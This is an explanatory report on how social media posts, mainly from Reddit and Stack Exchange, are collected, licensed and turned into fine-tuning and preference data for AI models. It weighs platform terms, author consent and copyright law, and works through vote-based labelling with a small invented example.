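# Social media posts as AI training data: provenance, consent and platform terms of use

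## From a user's post to a training set: the people, routes and permissions involved

Companies train conversational AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, partly on text that people wrote for one another on social platforms. Reddit, a well-known source, is a site of topic forums where users post under pseudonyms, reply in threads and vote replies up or down. *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Google and OpenAI had both acknowledged using Reddit's data by the spring of 2023. Developers get posts from X and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in much the same way.

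### Four parties

The person who wrote a post is its author and holds the copyright in its words. Copyright arises without registration, and the threshold for it is low. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide to European law for researchers who use social media data, cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that even an eleven-word extract can qualify if it carries its writer's personal stamp. A paragraph about someone's divorce easily passes that test, though a reply of "same here" presumably doesn't.

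The platform controls the servers, so it decides who can read the posts and how fast. It does not own the posts, but the user agreement, the contract everyone accepts when opening an account, gives it a licence to use them. In the EU, the platform may also hold a separate right in the whole collection, as a database it invested in building.

The collector is whoever copies posts off the platform, such as a university group, a company or a volunteer. The collector's copy does not change when the author later edits or deletes the original.

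The model developer trains a model on the copy. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters and does not store each post separately, but large language models do memorise some of their training text, as Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) point out in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, a paper on responsible data use. One organisation can have several of these roles. Reddit, for example, hosts the posts and also runs Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that draws on them.

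### Four routes off the platform

**The official API.** An application programming interface, or API, lets one program request data from another on agreed terms. The collector registers with the platform and receives a key, a string of characters that identifies the collector's program and is sent with each request. The server returns records in a fixed format. The platform also sets a rate limit, which on Reddit's free tier has been 100 queries a minute. Oh and colleagues consider a doctoral student who needs 100,000 posts from three political forums and judge the free tier sufficient.

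Reddit's API is a poor way to copy the whole site. In 2020 a single request returned at most 100 items (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*). At 100 requests a minute, fetching the 6.25 billion posts and comments that Reddit had accumulated by April 2019 would take more than 400 days.

Reddit is closing public access to its Data API. Under the timetable it published on September 30, 2026, it would accept no new access requests after October 31, start cutting off unregistered apps on January 12, 2027, and end public access altogether in March. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, notes that only partners with written agreements are exempt.

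**Scraping.** A scraper is a program that downloads the pages meant for human readers and extracts their text. It needs no API key, but it doesn't get the API's structured data, so the collector has to work out from the page layout who was replying to whom. Some collection falls between scraping and using the API. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI tool, Reddit Answers, used the API for posts and comments. Reddit offers researchers no API for the tool's replies, so the audit team typed queries into the public page at a limited rate and recorded the results. RSS feeds, which let a program check a forum for new items without logging in, also fell between the two. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that Reddit had announced it would stop supporting the feeds on November 13, 2026, because they were being used for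 scraping.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the scrapers they don't want and the pages those scrapers should leave alone, but the file can't block them. The technical standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that are "not a form of access authorization". Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, observed 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites for 40 days while varying the file. The bots complied less as the rules grew stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

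A website's opt-out file does not reliably record what the people behind the site want. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites for signals that opt out of AI training. Between 0.7% and 3.8% of sites had one, depending on the country. Unchanged defaults from web hosts and shop platforms accounted for 15% of these opt-outs in some countries and 78% in the Czech Republic. Between 60% and 95% of a vendor's sites had the opt-out when the vendor switched it on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Lawenda calls this delegated consent. People who post on a social platform have even less control, because the platform writes one file for the whole site and users cannot edit it. A missing opt-out is therefore no evidence of whether they agree to AI training, and an opt-out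 may protect the platform's business as much as their wishes.

A model developer can download posts that a third party has already collected in an archive. Pushshift, the best-known archive of Reddit, began in 2015 and published monthly files covering 651 million submissions (the posts that open a thread) and 5.6 billion comments, from June 2005 to April 2019. Its search API handled 500 million requests a month. Researchers preferred it to Reddit's official API because it returned more per query and could search the full text of comments.

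Archives make posts easier to obtain, but they cannot grant rights they never had. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of how parents and teenagers write about AI companions, took its posts from a newer archive, Arctic Shift. According to the study's ethics section, Arctic Shift supplies Reddit content with no licence attached, and the posts remain subject to Reddit's user agreement and developer terms. Archives can also keep posts that have been removed from the site. According to *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, Pushshift had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and some people used it specifically to find what others had removed.

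**Paid feeds.** In a data licensing deal, a company pays the platform for access under a negotiated contract. Reddit announced a paid tier of its API in April 2023, with higher limits and "broader usage rights" than the free one. These contracts will outlast the public API, according to the headline of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). This route gives the buyer the clearest permission from the platform, but the post's author is not a party to the contract.

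Oh and colleagues describe another channel, in which users download or hand over their own data. It is the only one that begins with the user agreeing, but developers seldom use it because it is slow.

### What a record contains

An API or archive provides a comment as a short list of named fields. Baumgartner and colleagues document seventeen for each Reddit comment, of which the following have consequences later.

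| Field | What it holds | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| body | The text of the comment | The material for training, and the part that copyright covers |
| author | The account name | Links the text to a person, which brings in privacy law |
| id | A code unique to the comment | Lets a collector find the comment again, for instance to delete it |
| parent_id | The code of the post or comment it answers | Joins a question to its replies |
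| score | Upvotes minus downvotes | Serves as a rough rating of quality |
| created_utc | The time of posting, in seconds since 1970 | Helps to establish which version of the platform's terms applied |
| retrieved_on | The time when Pushshift made its copy | Dates the copy, which will miss any later edit or deletion |

Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a posting time recorded as 1483228803, which means three seconds past midnight, Universal Time, on January 1, 2017. The score is approximate because Reddit deliberately alters it to hinder spam bots.

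None of the seventeen fields records a licence or any agreement from the author. Keeping every field is also not always wise. The doctoral student in Oh and colleagues' example collects no usernames, to protect the people who wrote the posts. But a collector who discards both the account name and the comment's code can't find an author's posts if that author later asks for their removal.

### What developers do with the text

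Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains the model to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which a strong pretrained model is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

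Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To make an assistant, the developer collects instructions or questions paired with good responses and trains the model to respond in the same way. Lambert says this stage mainly teaches format and prepares the model to follow instructions. Fine-tuning can also have a narrow purpose, as when the student in Oh and colleagues' example fine-tunes a small model to sort posts into left, centre and right.

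Preference data teaches the model which of several acceptable answers people favour. In the standard procedure, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in three stages, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt and people compare them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The fine-tuned model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Each comparison records which of two responses was preferred, but not by how much.

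Forum threads suit the last two stages unusually well. People on a forum take turns, as a user and an assistant do, whereas an encyclopaedia article contains no such exchange. Many threads open with a real question in the asker's own words, followed by several attempts to answer it. Users vote on these answers, so a developer can use a high-scoring and a low-scoring reply to the same question as a preference pair without paying anyone to label them.

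Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that the site holds things "you'd only ever say in therapy, or A.A., or never at all". He was explaining why the data was worth money, but an author might also mind its use in training because it is so personal.

### Three separate questions

Using social media posts as training data raises three separate questions: whether the platform permitted the use, whether the post's author agreed to it, and whether the law allows it. Discussions of training data often treat these as one question, usually by calling the posts "public". A use is terms-compliant if it keeps to the platform's contracts, whether or not any author knows of it. Author consent means the author's own agreement to the particular use. Legality depends on copyright, data protection and contract law, and on where the people involved live.

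Legal obligations concerning copyright, terms of service and privacy can conflict. Rogers and colleagues treat copyright and terms of service separately from privacy and describe conflicts between such principles. Twitter, for example, let researchers share only the identifying numbers of tweets and not their text, which gave users more control over their posts but made it impossible to share them anonymously. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), an effort to assemble training text with clean rights, warns that a developer who ignores terms prohibiting machine learning may face a contract claim even if a court finds the copying lawful under copyright.

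Suppose a woman in Lyon writes under a pseudonym on a public forum for health support that she stopped taking her antidepressant when she became pregnant. She describes the weeks that followed and asks whether others have had the same experience. Eleven people reply.

An AI company obtains the thread, with the platform's permission, through a paid feed. The woman accepted the user agreement when she opened her account, but such terms are long and many people accept them unread. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes the result as consent purportedly given by users who are not fully aware of what they agreed to. She may have licensed the post in a legal sense, but nobody asked her about training. EU law also gives special protection to health data, and the company's contract with the platform does not settle whether it may process hers. European data protection authorities have warned,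 in a report that Oh and colleagues quote, that a post being publicly accessible does not show that its author deliberately made the information public.

A university in the EU wants to use the same thread to train a model that detects distress, but the forum's terms forbid AI training. Copyright law may still allow this, because a 2019 EU directive gives research organisations a right to mine text they can lawfully access, and a contract cannot remove that right. A company has a weaker right, which the rightholder can block with a machine-readable notice such as robots.txt. Oh and colleagues caution that it remains unclear whether either right covers training AI models. The woman has still not agreed to anything, and data protection law binds both the university and the company.

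A third collector writes to her and asks for permission. Researchers did this for *FicSim* (2025), a dataset of fan fiction. They contacted each writer individually, explained the project, supplied a consent form and let writers withdraw at any time. They also promised not to train models on the stories. If the woman agrees, her consent covers the use she was told about. She still owns her words, so she can send the collector her own copy without going through the platform's API. Her consent does not cover the eleven replies, which belong to eleven other people. A question without its answers is of little use for fine-tuning, so the collector has to ask them too.

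When a dataset is large enough to train a model, almost nobody contacts the people who wrote the posts. *What Parents Can See* had institutional ethical approval and did not seek consent, both because of the number of posts and because asking would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive things they had disclosed in public. Instead, it paraphrased every excerpt and left the text of the posts out of its data release.

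## How discussion threads are turned into fine-tuning data

To train a conversational model, developers have to turn an archive's separate records of posts and comments into exchanges between people. They have done this in much the same way since about 2019, and several have published detailed descriptions of their methods. Each step discards some information about where a comment came from.

In an invented example, a woman posts in a cooking forum that her soup is too salty. Ana answers at 10:00, Ben at 10:05 and Carla at 11:00. Dev then asks Ben a follow-up question, and Eve tells Ben he is wrong. The thread has one post and five comments.

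### Download

Most of the datasets described here began with the monthly files of Pushshift, the Reddit archive. Baumgartner and colleagues published one file of posts and one of comments for each month, with one record per line. By April 2019 the files took up several terabytes and covered 2,888,885 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Pushshift asked users only for a citation, and by late 2019 more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used the data. Pushshift lost access to Reddit's API in 2023, but researchers still use old copies. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) used a version that covers 20,000 large subreddits up to December 2022, and a newer version covers 40,000.

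Collectors without an archive get far fewer posts. For the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a 2023 collection of paired Reddit answers, Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues found it very difficult to get more than the top 1,000 posts from each subreddit. They used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each of these, which brought the total to at most 7,500 per subreddit.

The records do not include the platform terms that applied on the day of collection, so that information is lost unless the collector writes it down. In notes on the dataset last updated on March 1, 2023, Ethayarajh's team wrote that they followed Reddit's API terms of use and had no written agreement with the company. Reddit announced its paid tier the next month.

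### Rebuilding the thread

Each comment has a code linking it to the item it answers, so a program can rebuild the thread as a tree, with the post at the root and a branch wherever two people answered the same item. A model processes text as a single sequence, so developers have flattened the tree in various ways.

For the Microsoft conversation model described in *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), each path from the post down to an unanswered comment became one training dialogue. The soup thread gives four such dialogues, and Ben's answer appears in two of them. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook trained the chatbot it released as BlenderBot. Facebook used each comment as a reply for the model to learn, with everything above it in the thread as context, so the soup thread gives five examples.

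*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a layout that keeps the whole tree in one text. The program writes out each branch in full before it starts the next, and a mask stops the model from using comments in other branches. When the model learns to predict Eve's reply, it can use the post and Ben's answer but nothing that Ana, Dev or Carla wrote.

Rebuilding a thread's reply tree is not always worthwhile. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of pretraining text, compared full threads, partial threads and separate comments, and found that models trained on separate comments performed best. That comparison concerned pretraining, though, and fine-tuning needs answers paired with the questions that prompted them.

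A single path through the comment tree omits both the competing answers and the forum's rules. Moderators of r/AskHistorians, for example, expect answers to cite their sources. Comment records have no field for a subreddit's rules, so nothing in the training set marks an answer as written for strict moderators.

### Filtering

Raw threads contain spam, automated messages and one-word replies, which developers remove with simple rules. Roller and colleagues dropped comments that were written by known bots, came from known non-English subreddits, contained a web link or had fewer than five characters. They also dropped comments more than seven levels deep in a thread or longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words). When they dropped a comment, they also dropped all the replies below it. This left 1.5 billion comments, the latest from July 2019.

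Zhang and colleagues instead selected English text by requiring each reply to contain at least one of the 50 most common English words. They filtered out offensive language by searching for phrases on a long list and excluding many subreddits where they expected to find it. They also removed bland replies, meaning those built almost entirely from three-word sequences that occurred more than 1,000 times in the data. The resulting dataset contains 147,116,725 dialogues from 2005 to 2017 and 1.8 billion words, an average of about 12 words per dialogue.

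Votes can also serve as a filter. The Stanford team kept a post only if it scored at least 10 and a comment only if at least one person had voted it up. It also left out edited posts, adult material and comments by moderators.

Some developers filter out comments marked as deleted or removed. Roller and colleagues did so, as did Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues list no such rule. Filtering this way misses any comment that its author deleted after Pushshift copied it. If Ben deleted his answer before that copy, Facebook's rule would also remove the replies by Dev and Eve, who had deleted nothing.

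### Cutting threads into context and reply

The developer next splits each exchange into a context, which the model reads, and a reply, which it learns to produce. Zhang and colleagues joined the turns end to end and trained the model to predict each word from everything before it, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. Every turn after the first counts as a reply, so the model learns to produce Ben's answer and also reads it as context for Dev's question. Askell and colleagues found that such training worked significantly better when only the model's errors on the reply counted.

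The joined text doesn't include the posts' dates, so an answer from 2006 about a medicine or a tax rule looks the same as one from 2019.

Reddit users often add "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") to a long post and summarise it in a sentence or two. A single post can then supply a whole training example, with the main text as the context and the summary as the reply. For *MentSum* (2022), a dataset of this sort drawn from mental-health posts, the developers searched Reddit dumps from 2005 to 2021 for "TL" and "DR" with up to three characters in between. Further filtering left 24,119 posts.

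Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a general collection of about 3 million such posts for summarisation research at OpenAI. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, posts from subreddits not on an approved list, posts on certain topics such as suicide, and posts of more than 512 tokens. That left 287,790 posts. They then kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, leaving 123,169, about 4% of the original collection.

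The approved list included r/cooking, r/travel and r/books, but 54% of the posts in the training set came from a single subreddit, r/relationships. About two thirds concerned relationships in some way, so a set chosen for clear writing and tidy summaries consisted largely of people describing their private lives. Stiennon and colleagues worried that this concentration might limit how widely their models would work.

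### Removing names and formatting the text

Most training formats drop the account name. The template used by Stiennon and colleagues contains the subreddit, title and post, followed by "TL;DR:", after which the model writes its summary. In one of their example posts, a man nervous about a first date gives his age, 20, and says how he met the woman and how they will travel to the beach. His account name is missing, but anyone who searched for his sentences would probably find the thread.

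Usernames may remain in the fine-tuning data. Askell and colleagues put a label before every Reddit comment to show who wrote it, which lets a model tell the speakers apart. They call the label the author's "alias", which could mean the Reddit account name or an invented substitute.

The Stanford dataset has no account names, but it keeps each post and comment's ID, subreddit, posting time and score. A developer who copies only the text into a training file loses the IDs needed to find deleted comments.

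### Turning votes into labels

The simplest way to make preference pairs from the soup thread is to label the answer with the higher score as better. If Ana's answer has a score of 12, Ben's 40 and Carla's 25, then Ben's is labelled better than Carla's, and both are labelled better than Ana's. Askell and colleagues applied this rule to Reddit. For each post, they sampled two comment sequences that differed only in the last comment and labelled the one with more upvotes as better.

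This rule ignores the clock. Early comments get more exposure and so tend to collect more votes. The Stanford team therefore accepted a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. (One line of their notes states the time condition the wrong way round, but their introduction and the data fields agree on this version.)

| Pair | Later comment | Higher score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
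| Ana (10:00, score 12) and Ben (10:05, score 40) | Ben | Ben | Usable, Ben better |
| Ana (10:00, score 12) and Carla (11:00, score 25) | Carla | Carla | Usable, Carla better |
| Ben (10:05, score 40) and Carla (11:00, score 25) | Carla | Ben | Dropped |

The rule drops the pair of Ben and Carla because Ben's answer had been on the page for 55 minutes before Carla wrote hers. Everyone who visited in that time could vote for his answer but not for hers. His 15-point lead may mean that readers preferred his answer, or it may come from his head start, and we can't tell which from the scores. Ben also finished 28 points ahead of Ana, but she answered before him, so a head start can't explain that lead.

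Askell and colleagues used another rule for Stack Exchange. They scored each answer as log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. If the soup thread were on Stack Exchange, Ana's 12 upvotes would give 4, and Ben's 40 and Carla's 25 would both give 5. The pair of Ben's and Carla's answers would drop out again, since the rule only uses pairs with different scores. If the woman accepted Carla's answer, Carla would win by 6 to 5, despite having fewer votes than Ben. Their Reddit rule would instead label Ben's answer better than Carla's.

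The reward model, also known as a preference model, reads the question with one of the answers and outputs a single number, r, as its score for that answer. Training tries to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error, which for each pair is

log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

If the model scores Ben's answer 2 and Ana's 0, the loss is log(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.13. Equal scores give 0.69, and the reverse order, with Ana at 2 and Ben at 0, gives 2.13. Training moves the two scores apart in the direction of the label, with the strongest adjustments where the model is most wrong. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that people prefer the better answer, which the Bradley–Terry model of choice gives as 1/(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better)). Stiennon and colleagues used the same loss in different notation, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it was still the most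 common one for reward models in 2026.

A pair records only which answer won, so Ben's 40 to 12 win over Ana counts the same as a 13 to 12 win would. The Stanford team suggest that developers keep only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other. Both usable pairs in the soup thread pass that test, with ratios of 3.3 and 2.1.

The labels measure popularity on Reddit, where everyone can see the scores. The Stanford team note that a high score attracts more upvotes, so the total differs from what independent judges would have produced. They also warn that the preferred answer may be less accurate. Paid judges may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. The voters alone determine the labels, but the records do not identify them.

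Developers also use Reddit votes to choose text that Reddit users did not write. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an 825-gibibyte collection of pretraining text, used upvotes on Reddit posts to assess the quality of the web pages they linked to. The pages chosen this way made up 10% of the mix, and answers from Stack Exchange made up another 5%.

### How much the data improved the models

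DialoGPT showed that a model could learn to reply from Reddit data alone. Zhang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, some from scratch and some starting from GPT-2, OpenAI's general model at the time. They compared the models' replies with several human replies to the same Reddit comment, using a measure that rewards overlap in informative phrases. The medium-sized model scored 3.08 when trained only on Reddit and 3.06 when it started from GPT-2. Starting from GPT-2 helped the smallest model, which scored 2.41 that way and 1.37 with Reddit alone.

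The best version of DialoGPT scored 6.05% on a standard measure of overlap with human replies, compared with 3.13% for real people and 1.47% for Microsoft's earlier chatbot, which was trained on Twitter. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that the model converses better than a person. A comment can have many good replies, and a model that aims for the most likely one will land near the middle of them, so it overlaps with more of the others than any single human reply does. Human judges strongly preferred DialoGPT to the Twitter-trained chatbot. Every test comment came from Reddit, so the results measure how well the model replies in the manner of Reddit much more than how useful it is as an assistant. The model also produced occasional toxic replies, so Microsoft at first held back the code for generating text.

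Roller and colleagues at Facebook pretrained models of up to 9.4 billion parameters on Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them on about 460,000 utterances from four sets of conversations that crowdworkers had written for the purpose. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and fine-tuning reduced the largest model's average perplexity on the crowdworkers' conversations from 12.95 to 8.59.

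Fine-tuning also made the replies less offensive. Roller and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over replies to Reddit comments. It flagged as offensive 17.8% of the replies from a small model trained only on Reddit, close to the 18.5% it flagged among human replies. After fine-tuning, the model's rate fell to 9.5%.

When people compared whole conversations, 75% said they would prefer BlenderBot to Meena, Google's chatbot, for a long conversation. The Reddit data accounts for only part of this preference, because fine-tuning and text-generation settings also made large differences. In one comparison, raters preferred a model with a minimum reply length over the same model without one by 83% to 17%. Facebook kept using Pushshift's Reddit archive, which was also in the training data for the models underlying *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

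Hired workers' judgments took OpenAI's summarisation models past the level of the Reddit users whose writing they had learned from. Stiennon and colleagues first trained models to imitate the summaries that users had written of their own posts, then improved them with a reward model trained on the workers' comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original user's in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference by about 5 points. The improved models also summarised news articles well with no training on news.

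Collecting human comparisons is expensive, so Anthropic turned to forum votes. Askell and colleagues added a stage called preference model pretraining, where a model learns from millions of ready-made pairs of better and worse text before it sees a small set of careful human judgments. They prepared 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from reverted vandalism, with the restored page as the better version. For Reddit, they chose about fifty subreddits, including r/science, r/changemyview and r/relationship_advice. Reddit later cited the paper in its lawsuit against Anthropic.

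The extra training stage helped models above roughly one billion parameters learn from few examples. It raised accuracy significantly when the final set had only 500 pairs, and by less when it had 5,000. The vote pairs worked poorly on their own and helped consistently only when the model was also trained to predict the text of the better answer. Converting each ranked pair into separate "good" and "bad" labels raised later accuracy by about 5% at 500 pairs compared with keeping the ranking. Askell and colleagues think a detailed ranking learned from one source hinders learning when the next task ranks things differently.

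The tests covered summaries, common sense and ethical judgments. The summary test used comparisons from OpenAI's Reddit work, so its text was not entirely new to models trained on the Reddit pairs. The gains on the other tests are better evidence that models learn something general from forum votes. Askell and colleagues left r/AmItheAsshole out of their Reddit pairs because one of the ethics tests drew on it.

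The Stanford dataset, which has 385,563 preferences from 18 subreddits, has been used to measure how predictable votes are. A mid-sized language model trained on it picked the preferred answer in 72–73% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% between subreddits. The team warn that models perform poorly on subjects unrelated to their training data, for example when a model trained on cooking answers judges advice about cars. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, has between one and ten million examples and adds data from Stack Exchange.

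Forum conversations seem to add much less to pretraining. The Falcon developers found that adding curated conversations, books and technical text to well-filtered web pages did not improve results in their tests. They included a small fraction of Reddit anyway, hoping it would help with uses their tests did not cover.

### Models and datasets since 2025

Researchers still use the early datasets. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained on 93,000 of the human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The posts behind those comparisons date from before 2020, and the choices that skewed them towards relationship advice affect every later project that uses them.

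New datasets use votes in much the same way. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model that helps people write supportive replies in Reddit's mental-health communities. The developers first fine-tuned the model on posts and comments selected using their scores. They then compared higher- and lower-scoring replies within the same thread, on the premise that votes show what a community finds supportive. They also paired the two top human comments with a reply from the fine-tuned model, and always labelled the model's reply as worse. They used the resulting 4,390 preference pairs to adjust the model directly, without a separate reward model.

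Other developers rewrite the posts before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text between pretraining and fine-tuning. Of these, 5.9 billion came from "Reddit To Flashcards", a set of synthetic questions and answers. The full set holds 21.6 billion tokens in 370 million items. Because the text is synthetic, someone who searched the training data for a sentence they had posted on Reddit would probably not find it, even if one of the flashcards came from their post.

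## What authors license to platforms, and what platforms sell to AI companies

Everyone who posts on Reddit grants it a licence, under section 5 of the Reddit User Agreement, that allows it to sell AI companies the use of their posts. Successive versions of the agreement are easy to compare because AB 587, a 2022 California law, required social media companies to file their terms of service with the state's Attorney General. Reddit's report for the first half of 2024 includes the version that took effect on September 16, 2024. People in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland have a separate version.

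### Reddit's licence, phrase by phrase

Section 5 of Reddit's user agreement leaves the author with "any ownership rights you have in Your Content", so commenters keep the copyright in what they write. The author also promises to hold all the rights needed to grant the licence. A user who pastes in a friend's poem makes that promise too, usually without holding those rights. Under the indemnity clause in the September 2023 agreement, that user would have to cover Reddit's costs if the poet sued. The same agreement capped Reddit's liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user had paid it in the previous six months, whichever was greater.

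The licence that authors grant Reddit is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". "Royalty-free" means that Reddit does not have to pay the author, however much it earns from the post.

A perpetual and irrevocable licence has no end date, and the author cannot withdraw it. Deleting a post does not end the licence. Under section 203 of the US Copyright Act, however, an author can end a licence 35 years after granting it, whatever the contract provides, so someone who posted in 2024 could do so in 2059. Even then, anyone who had already made a new work from the post under the licence could go on using that work.

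The data deals depend on authors granting platforms a transferable and sublicensable licence. In US law, someone with a non-exclusive copyright licence generally can't pass it on without the owner's permission. Authors give Reddit that permission in advance, so Reddit can license a comment to Google without asking the person who wrote it.

The agreement then lets Reddit copy, modify, store and distribute a post and prepare derivative works from it. These rights also cover any username, voice or likeness that comes with the post. Reddit may remove the metadata, and the author gives up "any claims and assertions of moral rights or attribution". Moral rights are a writer's rights to be named and to object to distortions of the work. Because of this waiver, a company that strips account names from its training files, as most do, breaks no promise the agreement makes to the author. The waiver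 does not work in every country. French law, for example, does not let authors give up their moral rights, so the woman in Lyon who wrote about her antidepressant still has hers.

A non-exclusive license lets the author license the same words to anyone else. Someone who has posted 500 answers about bicycle repair on Reddit can publish them as a book or sell them to an AI company that Reddit has turned away. The author would need to keep copies, since Reddit's user agreement restricts collecting data from the site.

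Reddit's users grant it only a non-exclusive license to their posts, which limits what it can do about scrapers. Under US law, only the owner of an exclusive right in a work can sue for infringement of that right. If a company copies ten million comments without permission, the copyright claims belong to the commenters, and Reddit has to rely on other claims, such as breach of contract. The commenters are unlikely to sue, because US law requires the owner of an American work to register it before going to court, and hardly anyone registers a Reddit comment.

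### When Reddit added AI training

The 2024 agreement gives the right "to train AI and machine learning models" as an example of what the licence includes, and refers readers to Reddit's Public Content Policy for details.

The two earlier filings contain the same licence without this sentence. One is the agreement of September 25, 2023, and the other is the agreement of February 15, 2024, which Reddit filed with its report for the last quarter of 2023. Reddit must therefore have added the sentence between the February version and the one it last revised on August 16, 2024.

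Google's agreement to train on Reddit posts took effect in February 2024, a week before Reddit filed to go public on February 22. By the time of the filing, the press was already reporting that the deal was worth $60 million (Robison, 2024, *Reddit’s reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer*). When the companies announced the deal, Reddit's contract with its users did not mention AI training.

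Whether the older wording already covered training depends on how a court would read it. Reddit evidently thought it did, because it called the new sentence "an example" of the licence's scope in its filing. The older licence was broad, covering copying, adapting and making derivative works in formats "now known or later developed", and it was already sublicensable. An agreement from the mid-2010s went further and let Reddit use posts for any purpose, including commercial ones, and authorise others to do the same.

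The older versions, however, explained the right to share posts with partners as a right of "syndication, broadcast, distribution, or publication". These are all ways of showing a post to readers, and training a model doesn't show it to anyone. The phrase about later formats refers to media and channels, which also suggests display. California law governs the agreement, and California courts can resolve a real ambiguity against whoever drafted the contract.

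US courts have disagreed about whether old licences cover new technologies. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a licence to show a film containing a song on television did not extend to videocassettes. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York held that Stravinsky's 1939 licence to use *The Rite of Spring* in a film did cover home video. Reddit's case looks stronger than Paramount's was, because Cohen's licence allowed only particular kinds of showing and did not mention later technologies. A court would probably find that Reddit could license posts for training before 2024, but nobody has tested the contract on this point.

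The older wording still matters because many authors never accepted the newer terms. Someone who posted from 2012 to 2019 and then left the site agreed only to the terms of those years. Few such users can have imagined a company training a chatbot on their posts, so the licence is weak evidence that they agreed to that use, even if it covers it.

### Stack Exchange and Creative Commons

Authors on Stack Exchange license their posts to the public as well as to the company. The public licence is Creative Commons BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, on two conditions. Attribution (BY) requires anyone who shares the work to credit the author, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Share-alike (SA) requires anyone who shares an adapted version to release it under the same licence or a compatible one. Posts from before April 2011 are under version 2.5, those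 from then until May 2018 are under 3.0, and later posts are under 4.0.

Both conditions apply to sharing. A developer who downloads a million answers and trains a model in private has not shared them, but one who publishes the dataset has to credit the authors and keep the licence. This rule covers the Stack Exchange answers in Stanford's SHP-2 data, for example.

The developer's obligations are much less clear when it releases the model. If a trained model counts as an adaptation of every answer in its training data, the share-alike condition would require the developer to license the whole model under BY-SA, and the attribution condition would require it to credit perhaps millions of people. Most developers act as though a model is not an adaptation. Creative Commons, the organisation that writes the licences, says the answer depends on the facts and on local copyright law. The conditions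 do not apply where copyright law allows the use without a licence, as US law may under fair use. The case for attribution is strongest when a model reproduces an answer nearly word for word.

Stack Exchange's terms contain a second grant, which gives the company a perpetual and irrevocable right to exploit posts commercially. The company can therefore sell access without relying on the public licence, and authors can't end either grant by deleting their answers. Small developers are still better off than on Reddit, because the public licence lets them use the text without the company's permission.

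They still need a copy. For years the company published regular archives of the whole network on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. In 2024 it moved them to its own site and asked downloaders to acknowledge that the archives were not for training large language models. The company can refuse future downloads to anyone who ignores this, but it can't take back the rights authors have already given to the public.

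### X, LinkedIn and Meta

The companies that own these three platforms often train their own models on users' posts, so the user agreement gives them much of the permission that an AI company would get from Reddit through a data deal.

X's terms of November 2024 are at least as broad as Reddit's. The licence covers use "for any purpose" and expressly includes training AI models, "whether generative or another type". It also lets X provide posts to other companies, and users accept that access to the service is their only compensation. The AI company xAI, which combined with X in 2025, trains its Grok models on public posts. X turned on the privacy setting that allows this by default in 2024, but users can turn it off. Under X's privacy policy, partners may also train their own models on the data of users who don't opt out.

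LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, began training generative models on members' profiles and posts in 2024, using a setting that was on by default. It first left out members in Europe, then included them from November 2025. Opting out stops future training but does not undo past training.

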